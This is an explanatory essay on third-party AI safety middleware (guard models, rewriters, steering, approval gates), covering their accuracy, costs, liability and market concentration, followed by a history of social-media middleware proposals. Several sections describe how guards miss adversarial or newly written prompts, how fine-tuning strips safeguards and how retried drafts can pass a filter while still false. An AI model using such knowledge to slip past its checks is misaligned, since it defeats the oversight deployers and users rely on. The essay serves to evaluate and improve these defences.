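# A third-party market for AI safety middleware: liability, concentration and user choice

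## What does it mean to buy AI safety from a separate supplier?

Safety middleware is software that sits between an AI model and the people or tools that use it, and checks, blocks or changes what passes between them. It is made by someone other than the company that trained the model. A business that builds a product on another firm's model can buy this software or download it free to keep the product from insulting customers, leaking private data or helping with a crime. As more of AI safety is handled this way, it depends less on any single company. This raises questions about legal responsibility, market power and whose standards the software should apply.

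### One chatbot, four parties

A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers might rent a language model from a model developer, the company that trained it, and pay by use. It might then buy a filter from a middleware supplier, a third company that never deals with the customers. This example is hypothetical, but real banks come close. OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026) describes ia.i, a chatbot that the Brazilian bank Itaú built with OpenAI's models. The first phase covered about 300,000 customers, and Itaú wants to reach all its customers by the end of 2026.

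*PLLuM* (2025), a description of a family of Polish language models, describes a filter called Guard that sits between the user and the model. The user's message goes to Guard first and then to the model, and the model's answer goes back through Guard before it reaches the user. If the answer fails a check, Guard can return a fixed text instead, or it can instruct the model to repair the answer, check the new version and deliver that. The PLLuM team built Guard partly with an open-source framework from another supplier, Guardrails AI, which offers hundreds of ready-made checks. A separate market in filters depends on their being easy to connect, and because Guard uses the same message format as OpenAI's interface, a programmer can connect an existing application to it without changing any code.

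The bank is the deployer, the business that puts a model into a product, and the customer is the user. In a typical arrangement the four parties stand like this:

| Party | Controls | Sees | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training, and any filters of its own | The requests that reach its model | The cost of training; collects fees from the bank |
| Deployer (the bank) | Which model and filter to use, their settings, what the chatbot may connect to | The conversations, and the fact that something blocked one | Both suppliers |
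| Middleware supplier | The filter's design and updates | The text it checks, if the filter runs on its machines | The cost of building the filter; collects a fee, or nothing if the filter is free |
| User (the customer) | What to type, and whether to use the chatbot | The final answer or refusal | Nothing directly |

Banks control only part of the life of the AI systems they use. The *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which the Association of Banks in Singapore wrote with ten banks and the consultancy Accenture, divides the life of an AI system into five stages. Banks control the last three, from bringing a model in to monitoring its output. Model developers mainly control the first two, which include gathering the training data.

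Model developers also run their own filters, which the bank did not buy. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents in business settings, records what a deployer receives when one of these filters blocks a request. Anthropic's interface returned the label "refusal", the category "cyber" and no content. Google's Gemini returned a message saying that its filters had blocked the request. A bank that gets such a message learns little more than that somebody else's rule applied.

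The company that hosts the model can add another safety layer. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant for the care of older adults built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has its own filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The assistant has instructions for answering harmful or sensitive messages, but Azure's filter blocks messages it rates as high-risk before they reach the application, so they never get those answers.

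A filter that runs on the supplier's machines needs a copy of the conversations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore limits cloud-run filters to cases where the data may lawfully leave the deployment and the buyer accepts that it cannot inspect the supplier's classifier. The first condition is a serious constraint for a bank with duties of secrecy.

Customers see less of this arrangement than anyone else. Some participants interviewed for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) pictured data flowing between a chatbot and its plug-ins with no parent company involved. If people can overlook Google's role in Gemini, they are unlikely to notice a filter supplier whose name never appears on the screen.

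### Training a model and checking it from outside

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend, including in situations nobody specified beforehand. Most of it happens in training. In the standard method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. This training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every business that rents the model also gets its alignment.

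The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats safeguards "baked into the model parameters" as a first line of defence and outside filters and monitors as a second. Neither is reliable. Training on human ratings rewards answers that please, so models learn to flatter. Attackers keep finding wordings that get past a model's training, and one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The experts rate content filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, but filters need extra computing power and attackers can exploit their weaknesses. The experts therefore recommend combining several safeguards for the harms that matter most.

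A filter doesn't change the model or improve its judgement. Suppose the bank does not want its chatbot to recommend shares. A model with the right training might explain why it can't and send the customer to a human adviser. An outside filter can act only after the model has written the tip, by deleting it or making the model try again. If the chatbot can also move money, checking its words won't be enough. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) places ordinary content filters between the model and the user, and argues for separate controls between the model's proposed actions and the company's own systems.

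A bank buys a separate filter partly because it costs less than changing the model. The Association of Banks in Singapore puts filtering in its lowest class of difficulty and, because of the cost, reserves changes to the model for the riskiest or most complex uses. The bank can also tighten a filter without waiting for the model developer, and keep it when switching to another model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls that apply while a model is in use, cites evidence that further training, possibly by someone other than the developer, can disable a model's safeguards. Controls outside the model can survive that training. The bank is still not buying alignment, because the filter only adds a layer of protection around a model that someone else aligned, well or badly.

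### Two products with one name

The word "middleware" covers two different arrangements, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tools that a platform obtains from outside and uses internally from open services that users choose for themselves. The bank's filter is the internal kind, because the bank buys it to police its own product. An open service acts for the user, who can drop it.

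Safety filters for businesses are already an industry. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) present a filter from their company, FutureAGI, that checks text, images and audio for toxicity, sexism, privacy breaches and prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input to hijack it). The *Guardrails* product page from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes checks on prompts and responses across several model providers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable platform, cites rival tools from NVIDIA, IBM and the team behind the Qwen models.

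The largest technology companies are also in this business, which blurs the line between model developer and middleware supplier. Amazon sells a configurable filter for the models on its cloud, according to Ansari. OpenAI offers a free classifier that any programmer can call. Google develops Gemini, but it is an outside supplier when a customer uses one of Anthropic's models on Google's cloud, because it screens the incoming images for suspected child abuse material separately from whatever Anthropic does.

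Filters that users choose themselves are still mostly a proposal, which a Stanford working group made for social media in 2020. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) found one working example, NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of news sources. ProMarket, an outlet on competition policy, reports that companies are testing versions of the idea. For AI, Hogg and colleagues said only "soon, perhaps", and they were referring to AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

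When the bank buys the filter, it signs a contract with the supplier, and a customer harmed by a failure is not a party to that contract. When the customer chooses the filter, the customer deals directly with the supplier, and the bank can argue that the customer knowingly accepted the risk.

The two kinds of supplier also reach their customers differently. A supplier to businesses has to persuade a purchasing department, which may find it easiest to use whatever its cloud provider already offers. A supplier to users first needs permission from the company that runs the platform or chatbot. Hogg and colleagues concluded that open middleware depends on the cooperation of the big platforms, and a bank has no obvious reason to let an outside supplier's software rewrite its chatbot's answers. Filters that users pick are meant to give them a choice, whereas a bank's customer can only accept the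 bank's filter or stop using its chatbot.

### What nobody may switch off

Mandatory safeguards are those that neither the deployer nor the user may switch off, whoever supplies them. A company or a legislature can impose them. Google, for example, does not let customers configure its cloud filter for child sexual abuse material, according to Ansari. The SAFE BOTs Act, a proposed US law, would require a chatbot to point a minor who brings up suicide to crisis hotlines, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours the bill over outright bans.

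Value filters go beyond what the law requires and apply a particular moral, religious, political or personal standard. Keller, in *The Future of Platform Power*, imagines people browsing "a G-rated version of Facebook from Disney". In the bank's case, a Muslim customer might want a filter that removes every suggestion of an interest-bearing loan. Another customer would find that filter useless or worse, and neither is mistaken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of what a chatbot should tell a family divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. People disagree about the right answer, so no single model can be trained to match everyone's preferences. Among other responses, researchers have tried fitting a system to each user.

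The two categories can be hard to separate within a single product. Google also offers adjustable filters for four kinds of content (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material), with five possible settings for how much to block. These filters are not mandatory, since the bank can loosen them, but they are hardly value filters in Keller's sense either, because the bank chooses the settings for its customers.

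### Who answers, who supplies and who chooses

Suppose the bank's chatbot falsely tells a customer that missing a mortgage payment carries no penalty. The filter under-blocks, meaning it lets through something the policy forbids, and the customer loses money. The model developer trained a model that sometimes makes things up, the bank put it in front of customers, and the supplier's filter missed the error, so each can blame the other two. The law firm Hogan Lovells highlights this uncertainty over liability in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, noting that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that several actors share the responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that those actors share little information with one another. The Singapore banks listed "Lack of Third-Party Accountability" among the risks of generative AI, but ruled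 it outside the scope of their handbook and recommended that other committees take it up.

Better engineering won't eliminate filtering errors for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether each output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for "never print a sixteen-digit number", but Turing's 1936 work implies that none exists for "never supply a computer program that would run forever". A supplier may therefore promise perfection for particular rules but not in general, and somebody has to bear the losses when a filter fails. The paper concludes that neither the promise of perfection nor its impossibility excuses anyone from responsibility.

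Separate supply also creates a new layer of the market, which a few firms might come to dominate. A filter has to sit between the model and the user, and whoever runs the model or the cloud controls that connection. Such a firm can bundle its own filter or make it hard for outside suppliers to compete. If most banks used the same two or three filters, those suppliers would in effect decide what bank chatbots may say.

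The third difficulty is that the buyer of the filter and the person it affects are different people. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOp*, a security company's pitch to businesses, tells them that "your objectives are to protect your own assets". It warns of a Delaware case in which a chief executive's ChatGPT logs served as proof of an intention to breach a contract. Customers benefit from some of the same protection, since they don't want their account details to leak either. But their interests differ from the buyer's when it comes to over-blocking, which means stopping something that the policy allows. The bank may read in the newspaper that its chatbot gave an offensive answer, but it may never hear about a customer deep in debt who asked for help in desperate words and got a stock refusal. A bank that sets its filter by the complaints it receives will therefore tend to make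 it too strict, which will hurt its customers.

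## How does safety middleware work, and what can it not do?

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot to send €500 to her sister, and also asks whether she can skip this month's mortgage payment. An input check scans the message before it reaches the model. If the check finds a forbidden request, the customer gets a stock refusal and the model never runs. Here it finds nothing wrong, so the model runs. To send the money, the model needs a tool, which is a function of the bank's systems that the bank has connected to the chatbot. The model writes a tool call that names the payee and the amount. An approval gate checks the call and allows it, refuses it or asks the customer to confirm. The model then drafts an answer about the mortgage, and an output check scans the draft before the customer sees it. A log records every decision, so that the bank can later work out which check stopped a message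 or failed to stop it.

Few products cover all of these points. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks Uber runs on a customer-facing agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A single open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) checks each request before the agent acts and each answer before the customer sees it. It does not inspect the agent's actions in between, so a bank that copied this design would still need an approval gate for the €500.

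### What each type reads, and where it fails

The simplest guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, learn a fixed list of harms in training. They label a message or conversation "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category such as hate or self-harm. They are weak on anything outside the list. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that a large version of ShieldGemma flagged only 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. The bank's rule against recommending shares is unlikely to be on any standard list.

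Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the model in *AdaGuard* (2026), read a written policy at run time. The bank could therefore add its rule about shares and enforce it the same day, without retraining the model. AdaGuard takes a list of rules in ordinary language and a record of the interaction, writes a short analysis, and then lists the rules that the interaction broke. A mid-sized version classified 89.3% of cases correctly on one test and 71.8% on another.

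These models become less accurate as the policy gets more complicated. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. When the rules were independent, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 38.6% of cases. That fell to 2.0% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 0.2% when the policy also used invented concepts. GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model overall, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three levels.

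Exact agreement is a harsh standard, since the average case broke about six rules and a filter that found five of them would still block the message. But some of the errors would matter to a bank. Models often matched keywords without checking the context, and GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a statement the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or denied. Real policies also have many exceptions. Showing gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with the related rules already sorted, raised its score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%, but it requires a separate run for every rule.

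A rewriter returns a corrected answer instead of a verdict. *Aligner*, an early example published in 2024 from Peking University, trained a small model on pairs of worse and better answers. The model reads a question and another model's answer, then writes an improved version. A rewriter can soften a rude reply or remove a share tip. It can't correct a false statement about the bank's mortgage terms unless somebody gives it those terms, and it can add mistakes of its own.

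Steering acts while the model is still writing. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate reward model, trained to score text for safety, can change which token comes next. In a simple version, the system gives each candidate token *y*, following the text *x*, the score

log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *w* · *r*(*x*, *y*)

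Here *p* is the main model's probability, *r* is the reward model's rating of the text with *y* added, and *w* sets how much that rating counts. The reward model has no effect if *w* is zero, but if *w* is very large, the text may get high safety ratings and be of little use. The reward model also has to rate unfinished sentences, whose meaning can depend on what comes next. For example, "You can skip a payment" might continue with "only if you have agreed it with us first".

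A related method adjusts the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) found that this made answers less harmful than the unmodified model's in 23 of 32 comparisons. The method worked better on Llama and Phi-3 models than on Google's Gemma.

Safety adapters change the model itself. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a user merges into an open-weight model, usually to make it an expert in a field such as medicine or law. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) found that models with such adapters complied with 69.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.4% when the adapter's training had included safety examples. Their repair tool converts an unsafe adapter into a safer one without the original training data. It cut average compliance from about 70% to 13% and, by their measure,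 kept 88% of the specialist knowledge. Someone has to train the tool separately for each base model.

An approval gate for an agent reads a proposed tool call and the rules that apply to it. It fails when the tool call doesn't show the danger. For example, a €500 transfer looks the same whether the customer is helping her sister or a fraudster has talked her into it.

Gates can also slow legitimate work or flag it by mistake. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that carry out physical tasks. The slowest guard made safe tasks take about 20 times as long. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plan, but under 3% when it checked at the earlier perception stage.

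### Which products need the developer's consent

Guard models and rewriters need only text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared four well-known guard models, all of which worked from raw text without access to the main model's activations. The bank can attach such a product to any model it rents, because the text already passes through the bank's own systems.

Steering with a reward model requires access to the token probabilities and some control over which token comes next. The model's developer decides whether outsiders get either. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) could read token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini, because the interface hid them. A product that relied on those probabilities would have stopped working when customers upgraded. Adapters and changes to activations require access to the model's weights, which the developer of a closed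 model keeps private.

| Type | Goes in | Comes out | Typical failure | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-category guard model | A message or conversation | Safe or unsafe, often with a category | Harms outside its list | Text only |
| Policy-reading guard model | Written rules and a conversation | A verdict, often with the rules broken | Exceptions and unfamiliar concepts | Text only |
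| Rewriter | A question and a draft answer | A corrected answer | Facts it does not have | Text only |
| Steering with a reward model | Unfinished text and candidate tokens | A different choice of next token | Misjudging unfinished sentences | Token probabilities and control of the output |
| Steering through activations | The model's internal numbers | Changed internal numbers | Uneven results across models | Weights |
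| Safety adapter or adapter repair | The model's or adapter's parameters | Changed parameters | Needs retraining for each base model | Weights |
| Approval gate | A proposed action and the rules | Allow, refuse or ask | Dangers outside the tool call | None, if the deployer runs the tools |

An outside supplier can sell products that inspect or edit a closed model's output. But products that change how the model itself works require the developer's cooperation, and the developer may prefer to sell its own version.

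### A million requests a day

Filtering is harder than a filter's accuracy suggests because most of the bank's customers want nothing harmful. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
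| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct, or about 9%. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the correct share of blocks is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if a filter caught every harmful request, only 9.1% of its blocks would be correct. Halving the wrongful blocks instead would raise the figure to 16%. If 1% of requests were harmful rather than 0.1%, about half of the original filter's blocks would be correct, so the same product can perform very differently for buyers with different rates of harmful requests.

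Each day the filter stops 950 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so only about nine per cent of its blocks are correct. It is still worth using if letting one harmful request through does more damage than about ten and a half wrongful blocks. That is easy to believe if the harm is fraud and the blocked customer only has to rephrase a question, but less obvious if the harm is a rude answer and the blocked customer is trying to report a stolen card. Having an employee review every block for one minute would take 182 hours of work a day.

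Hu scored general-purpose models with a similar calculation. When at most 5% of the content was harmful, the model that scored best missed 54% of harmful items. It came out ahead because it seldom flagged harmless ones. Models that missed less did better once Hu counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The buyer has to choose that weighting, because a supplier can't settle it by improving its product.

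### How accurate the filters are in tests

The assumed 1% of wrongful blocks is realistic for a chatbot with a narrow job. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's chosen model approved 99–100% of legitimate requests. It also approved 15% of a general set of adversarial requests, so a 95% catch rate may be optimistic. Smaller models blocked many more legitimate requests, and one approved only 49–67%.

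Independent tests of guard models found higher error rates. Hu ran four guard models on the same items from six public test sets, and about half the items were harmful. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, which covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%. These are older models, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its own, newer filter also missed 30.1% of harmful responses on the test where it did worst, while wrongly flagging 4.9% of safe ones.

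False alarms vary just as widely. *Exstill* (2026), which promotes a rival guard model, found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless items, compared with 9.8% for its own model. The bank could not tolerate rates like these, but it would probably see lower ones, because test sets often include many innocent messages that sound dangerous, unlike most customer questions about standing orders.

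Determined users can defeat safety filters, and a filter's high score on public tests may not carry over to new requests. Young (2025) compared ten open guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The model with the best overall score correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts, though Young could not prove this.

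Results also depend on the language and on how the policy is written. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew rules from 17 regulatory sources and included test cases in 13 language settings. Some forbidden requests were disguised as routine professional enquiries. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of those, the largest Qwen3Guard tested caught 4%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request and the other two, which use fixed categories, did not. But it does show that a standard list of harms helps little with a particular country's rules. The paper's own guard model, trained on data from the same project, caught 97% but wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless requests in that group.

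The size of the language gap varies from test to test. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared a Qwen guard with human judges on 50 harmful prompts per language. The guard's verdicts matched the judges' in every case in Korean but in only 70% of cases in Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) looked at models' own safeguards and found they tended to be only slightly weaker outside English.

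Even the language a policy is written in can change a guard's verdict. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three policy-reading guards on answers to questions about asylum, using the same policy in English and Farsi. Glider's scores for the same answer differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36–53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. FlowJudge's scores almost never differed by that much, but it was lenient in general, so its consistency may not mean much.

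The Mozilla.ai testers also found that guards marked laws and contact details as valid without any means of looking them up. An output check could likewise pass the false claim about mortgage penalties, because it cannot verify the claim without the loan contract.

People don't always agree on the right verdict. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose models with human moderators on posts from the social network Bluesky. On rudeness, pairs of human moderators agreed on 83–92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's own moderators on 84–91%. A supplier that promised 99% accuracy on a rule as loose as "don't be rude" would have to say whose judgement it was matching.

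### Delay and running costs

A blocking check has to finish before the conversation can continue, so every check adds to the wait. Uber wanted verdicts in under 100 milliseconds. OpenAI and Anthropic models accessed over the internet couldn't meet that limit consistently, so Uber ran an open-weight model on its own machines, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds. A stricter model let through 7% of the general adversarial requests instead of 15%, but it took 150 milliseconds and Uber turned it down. For a chatbot that already takes several seconds to answer, saving 55 milliseconds seems a poor reason to let through more than twice as many of these requests.

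Safety middleware can run on affordable hardware. Chou and colleagues chose open-weight models that each fit on a single consumer graphics card, and these detected 81–97% of rule-breaking posts while correctly passing 91–100% of acceptable ones. The four proprietary models did about as well. Thorough checking takes more computing, whether it means running the model separately for every rule or repeating runs to see if a verdict is stable. Mozilla.ai's testers repeated their runs for only one of the three guards because the other two needed too much time and memory. Switching between products is getting easier. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes any-guardrail, free software from Mozilla.ai that lets a programmer swap one guard for another through a single interface.

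### Can alignment be a separate component?

The evidence suggests that safety middleware cannot align a badly aligned model, at least with the products that an outside supplier can sell for a closed model. The bank therefore probably can't rent the most capable model available, regardless of its alignment, and buy the alignment from another company.

A filter can reject a bad share tip, but that doesn't change the model's aims, and its next draft may give the same advice in words the filter doesn't recognise. If the system keeps generating drafts until one passes, it selects for answers that satisfy the filter, and those answers may still be false.

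A filter can also get credit for refusals that come from the model behind it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a realistic text setting and found that the filter accounted for only 41–45% of the refusals credited to it, while the model's own training accounted for the rest. A bank that kept the same filter but switched to a badly aligned model could therefore lose much of the protection it had attributed to the filter.

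Long tasks are harder still to check, because most checks cover only fragments of them. The bank's agent might spend a week reorganising a customer's finances and make forty payments, each one permitted, that together leave her unable to pay her rent by Friday. No single payment would reveal the harm. Some guard models read the whole record of an agent's work, and *UniGuard* (2026) treats them as a separate class from those that judge single messages and those that apply written policies. But a guard that reads the whole record may recognise the pattern only after most of the money has gone.

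Safety adapters come closest to making alignment a separate part, because they change the model itself. Arazzi and colleagues compared unsafe adapters with safe versions of the same adapters. They found that the necessary correction pointed in an almost unrelated direction from one field to the next, so the correction for a medical adapter did not make a legal one safe. Their tool therefore calculates a different correction for each adapter. Even so, the repaired adapters complied with far more harmful prompts than adapters whose original training included safety examples.

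Defenders of middleware can argue that a check is worth buying if it lowers the risk, even if it doesn't align the model. There is good evidence that a check can do this. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard at Amazon's AWS AI Labs to judge agents' tool calls against a policy. They compared it with putting the policy in the agent's instructions, using 254 scenarios held out of training. The guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44%, so if 20 attacks in 100 had succeeded before, 11 or 12 would succeed with the guard in place. It also rejected fewer legitimate requests, so the reduction did not come from refusing more of everything. A second filter can help further if it catches requests that the first one misses.

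The buyer also doesn't always have to foresee every harm. Pal and colleagues' filter caught 93.5% of requests outside the agent's job when it was given a refined list of what the agent was for, but only 14.5% when it was given a list of forbidden requests. A bank can list what its chatbot is for because the purpose is narrow, but almost nothing falls outside the job of a general assistant, which people use for everything from tax returns to grief.

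The case for third-party middleware is strongest where the agent's job is narrow and harm can be detected in a single message or action. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about accounts can buy a good deal of protection from an outside supplier. If it wants an agent to run a customer's finances for a week, it depends much more on how the developer trained the model.

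## What did middleware for social media achieve?

A bank that buys a filter is protecting its own product, whereas the idea that users should choose their own filters comes from social media. It has now been tried on a platform with more than 45 million users, where volunteers have built tens of thousands of feeds that anyone can use for free. Few of the feeds have found much of an audience, and most of the people who run them are unpaid.

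### The Stanford proposal

In January 2020, a group of scholars led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama began studying the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple. The group produced the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. In a debate transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), Fukuyama recalled that the work had started as a project on competition law. The scholars changed course because competition law deals with economic harm, and they had come to think that the worst harm was political. Google, Facebook and Twitter had become the main channels for political speech, and they could amplify or silence whomever they liked.

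Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* reprints a passage in which Fukuyama and two other members of the group compared this power to a loaded weapon lying on a table. They thought the people then at the table probably wouldn't fire it, but somebody with worse intentions could pick it up. In 2021, the year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Fukuyama asked readers who were content with its management to imagine the company in the hands of a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch.

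The working group described the remedy as "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers" (quoted by Hogg and colleagues). Competing companies would label, rank or filter political content, and each user would choose among them. A group of universities, for example, might back a service that rated the academic credibility of websites. Platforms would have to open their interfaces so that other companies' software could read or change what the platforms show, and they might also have to share some advertising revenue. According to Stanford HAI, Fukuyama wanted a new government agency for digital regulation, because no existing one could do the job.

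Fukuyama's *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021) rejected four other remedies, including breaking up the largest companies. Fukuyama expected a breakup to take ten years and then fail, because people join the network their friends use, and one of the smaller companies split from Facebook would soon be as big as the original. The article also rejected letting users take their data to a rival, because the most valuable data is the record of what people did on a platform, and it's unclear what a like on Pinterest would mean on Facebook. Fukuyama noted that twenty years of work on portable medical records had not succeeded. Stricter privacy law, another of the remedies, might protect the incumbents, which already held large amounts of data that a newcomer would then be unable to collect.

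The remaining option was to regulate content directly. The First Amendment prevents the US government from banning most false or hateful speech, and Fukuyama doubted that Americans could agree on what counted as balanced coverage when perhaps a third of them believed the 2020 election had been stolen.

Much of this case rests on what was politically possible in the United States. Fukuyama accepted that countries such as Germany and Denmark, where people trust the government more, could regulate content directly. The argument against moving data between platforms also partly applies to middleware, since a supplier that served both Facebook and Twitter would have to interpret two very different sets of data.

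### The critics and Fukuyama's reply

The *Journal of Democracy* published four responses in July 2021. Three of them doubted that middleware would do much about lies and abuse online.

Faris and Donovan, in *Quarantining Misinformation* (2021), welcomed more control for users but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. They worried more about people who set out to manipulate debate and harass others, and who could exploit middleware too. *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (2021), a summary by Reisman, who supports middleware, quotes their concern about "fragmentation by design", meaning that people with different filters would have less and less in common. Faris and Donovan suggested hiring thousands of librarians to form the core of a middleware industry, and wanted the platforms to do more in the meantime. The platforms evidently could do more, since they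 acted against disinformation after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, as *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (2026) notes.

Maréchal's *Fixing the Business Model* (2021) argued that middleware "merely displaces the perverse incentives" of targeted advertising. A supplier that takes a share of advertising revenue also earns more when its users stay online longer. One funded by a government or a foundation will reflect that funder's priorities. Maréchal doubted that users would pay for middleware themselves, and preferred to limit the data that companies may collect for advertising.

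In the later debate Maréchal also argued that competing suppliers could probably offer different algorithms for ranking posts, but that a few large organisations under close supervision might be better at moderation, which takes a lot of skilled human work in many languages. She still thought middleware was worth trying.

Ghosh and Srinivasan argued in *Reining in Big Tech* (2021) that outsourcing moderation would leave the platforms' economic power over consumers largely intact. They called for privacy rights, open algorithms and more competition, and suggested regulating the biggest platforms as utilities.

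Fukuyama's reply, *Solving for a Moving Target* (2021), was mainly about legitimacy. Most of the speech that troubled the critics was lawful, and he thought neither governments nor companies had the right to suppress it. In his view, public policy could only aim to stop platforms from spreading it artificially or from silencing people. He expected somebody to launch a filter that amplified everything Donald Trump said, and he was prepared to accept that.

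Keller supported him, warning that a big platform company answers to its advertisers and to any government that controls a profitable market. China, for example, got Apple to remove the *New York Times* app from its Chinese app store. Keller was responding to people who want platforms to stay big because a big company can suppress harmful speech that the government is not allowed to ban.

The reply works better against Faris and Donovan than against Maréchal. Anyone who believes that the state must tolerate lawful falsehoods can accept that protecting free speech means some filters will spread them. But Fukuyama proposed funding middleware by making platforms share their advertising revenue, the arrangement Maréchal had objected to.

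Fukuyama also scaled the proposal down. The working group had left open whether middleware might replace a platform's whole interface, but by July 2021 it thought only a lighter version was politically feasible, in which outside services add labels or ratings to what the platform shows. Platforms would still remove pornography, graphic violence and incitement, because that work is difficult and expensive. This division resembles the one between mandatory safeguards and value filters in AI, and the line is just as hard to draw, since even mask-wearing, as Fukuyama conceded, had become political.

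### Keller's four problems

Keller, a former Google lawyer, supported the plan but listed four problems that somebody would have to solve first.

The first question was whether a small company could process a large platform's data. Hogg and colleagues estimated that X (formerly Twitter) carries perhaps 500 million posts a day. A service that replaced the platform's ranking would need to take in all of these posts and choose among them in a fraction of a second whenever a user opened the app. Filtering is much easier, because the filter only has to check the posts that the platform has already picked for one person. Researchers have tested new rankings in a similar way, without the platforms' permission, by reordering posts on their way to the user's screen.

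A more ambitious solution is to run the supplier's software on the platform's own servers. The supplier would need little equipment and would never have to see private data. But the platform would have to become something like a cloud-computing company for its competitors, which it is unlikely to do unless it earns money from it or a law requires it.

Revenue was the second problem. Keller didn't claim to have an answer, but expected little to happen without a profit motive. Hogg and colleagues list subscriptions, small payments per use, shared advertising revenue, grants and donations as possible sources. Many of these have worked for some online service, though small payments tend to put people off because they fear an unexpectedly large bill.

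The third was the cost of judging content. Facebook employed tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and no small supplier could match that. Keller suggested that suppliers might share factual research. If a risqué Brazilian song went viral, one of them could pay for a translation of the lyrics, and each could then decide whether to show the song.

Nobody had built such a database when Keller wrote. Suppliers that rely on the same descriptions may also make the same judgements, which would bring back the uniformity that middleware was meant to end. Platforms already share a list of digital fingerprints of violent extremist material, and Keller complained that nobody outside knew which images and videos were on the list or how many were there by mistake.

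The fourth problem Keller raised was other people's privacy. A Facebook user can let a middleware supplier read her own posts, but her cousin may have shared breastfeeding photographs with a small group of friends and never agreed to show them to a start-up. Fukuyama's answer was that suppliers should not see privately shared posts. That protects the cousin, but it also prevents the filter from labelling what the cousin tells her friends about vaccines.

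Middleware without access to private posts would miss a lot of content. In the data Keller cites, the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 posted publicly. On Twitter, about 13% of posts were private. But giving suppliers access would repeat the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which people who agreed to share their Facebook data with an outside company also handed over their friends' data. Keller had not seen a convincing technical solution and thought society would have to give up some privacy or some competition.

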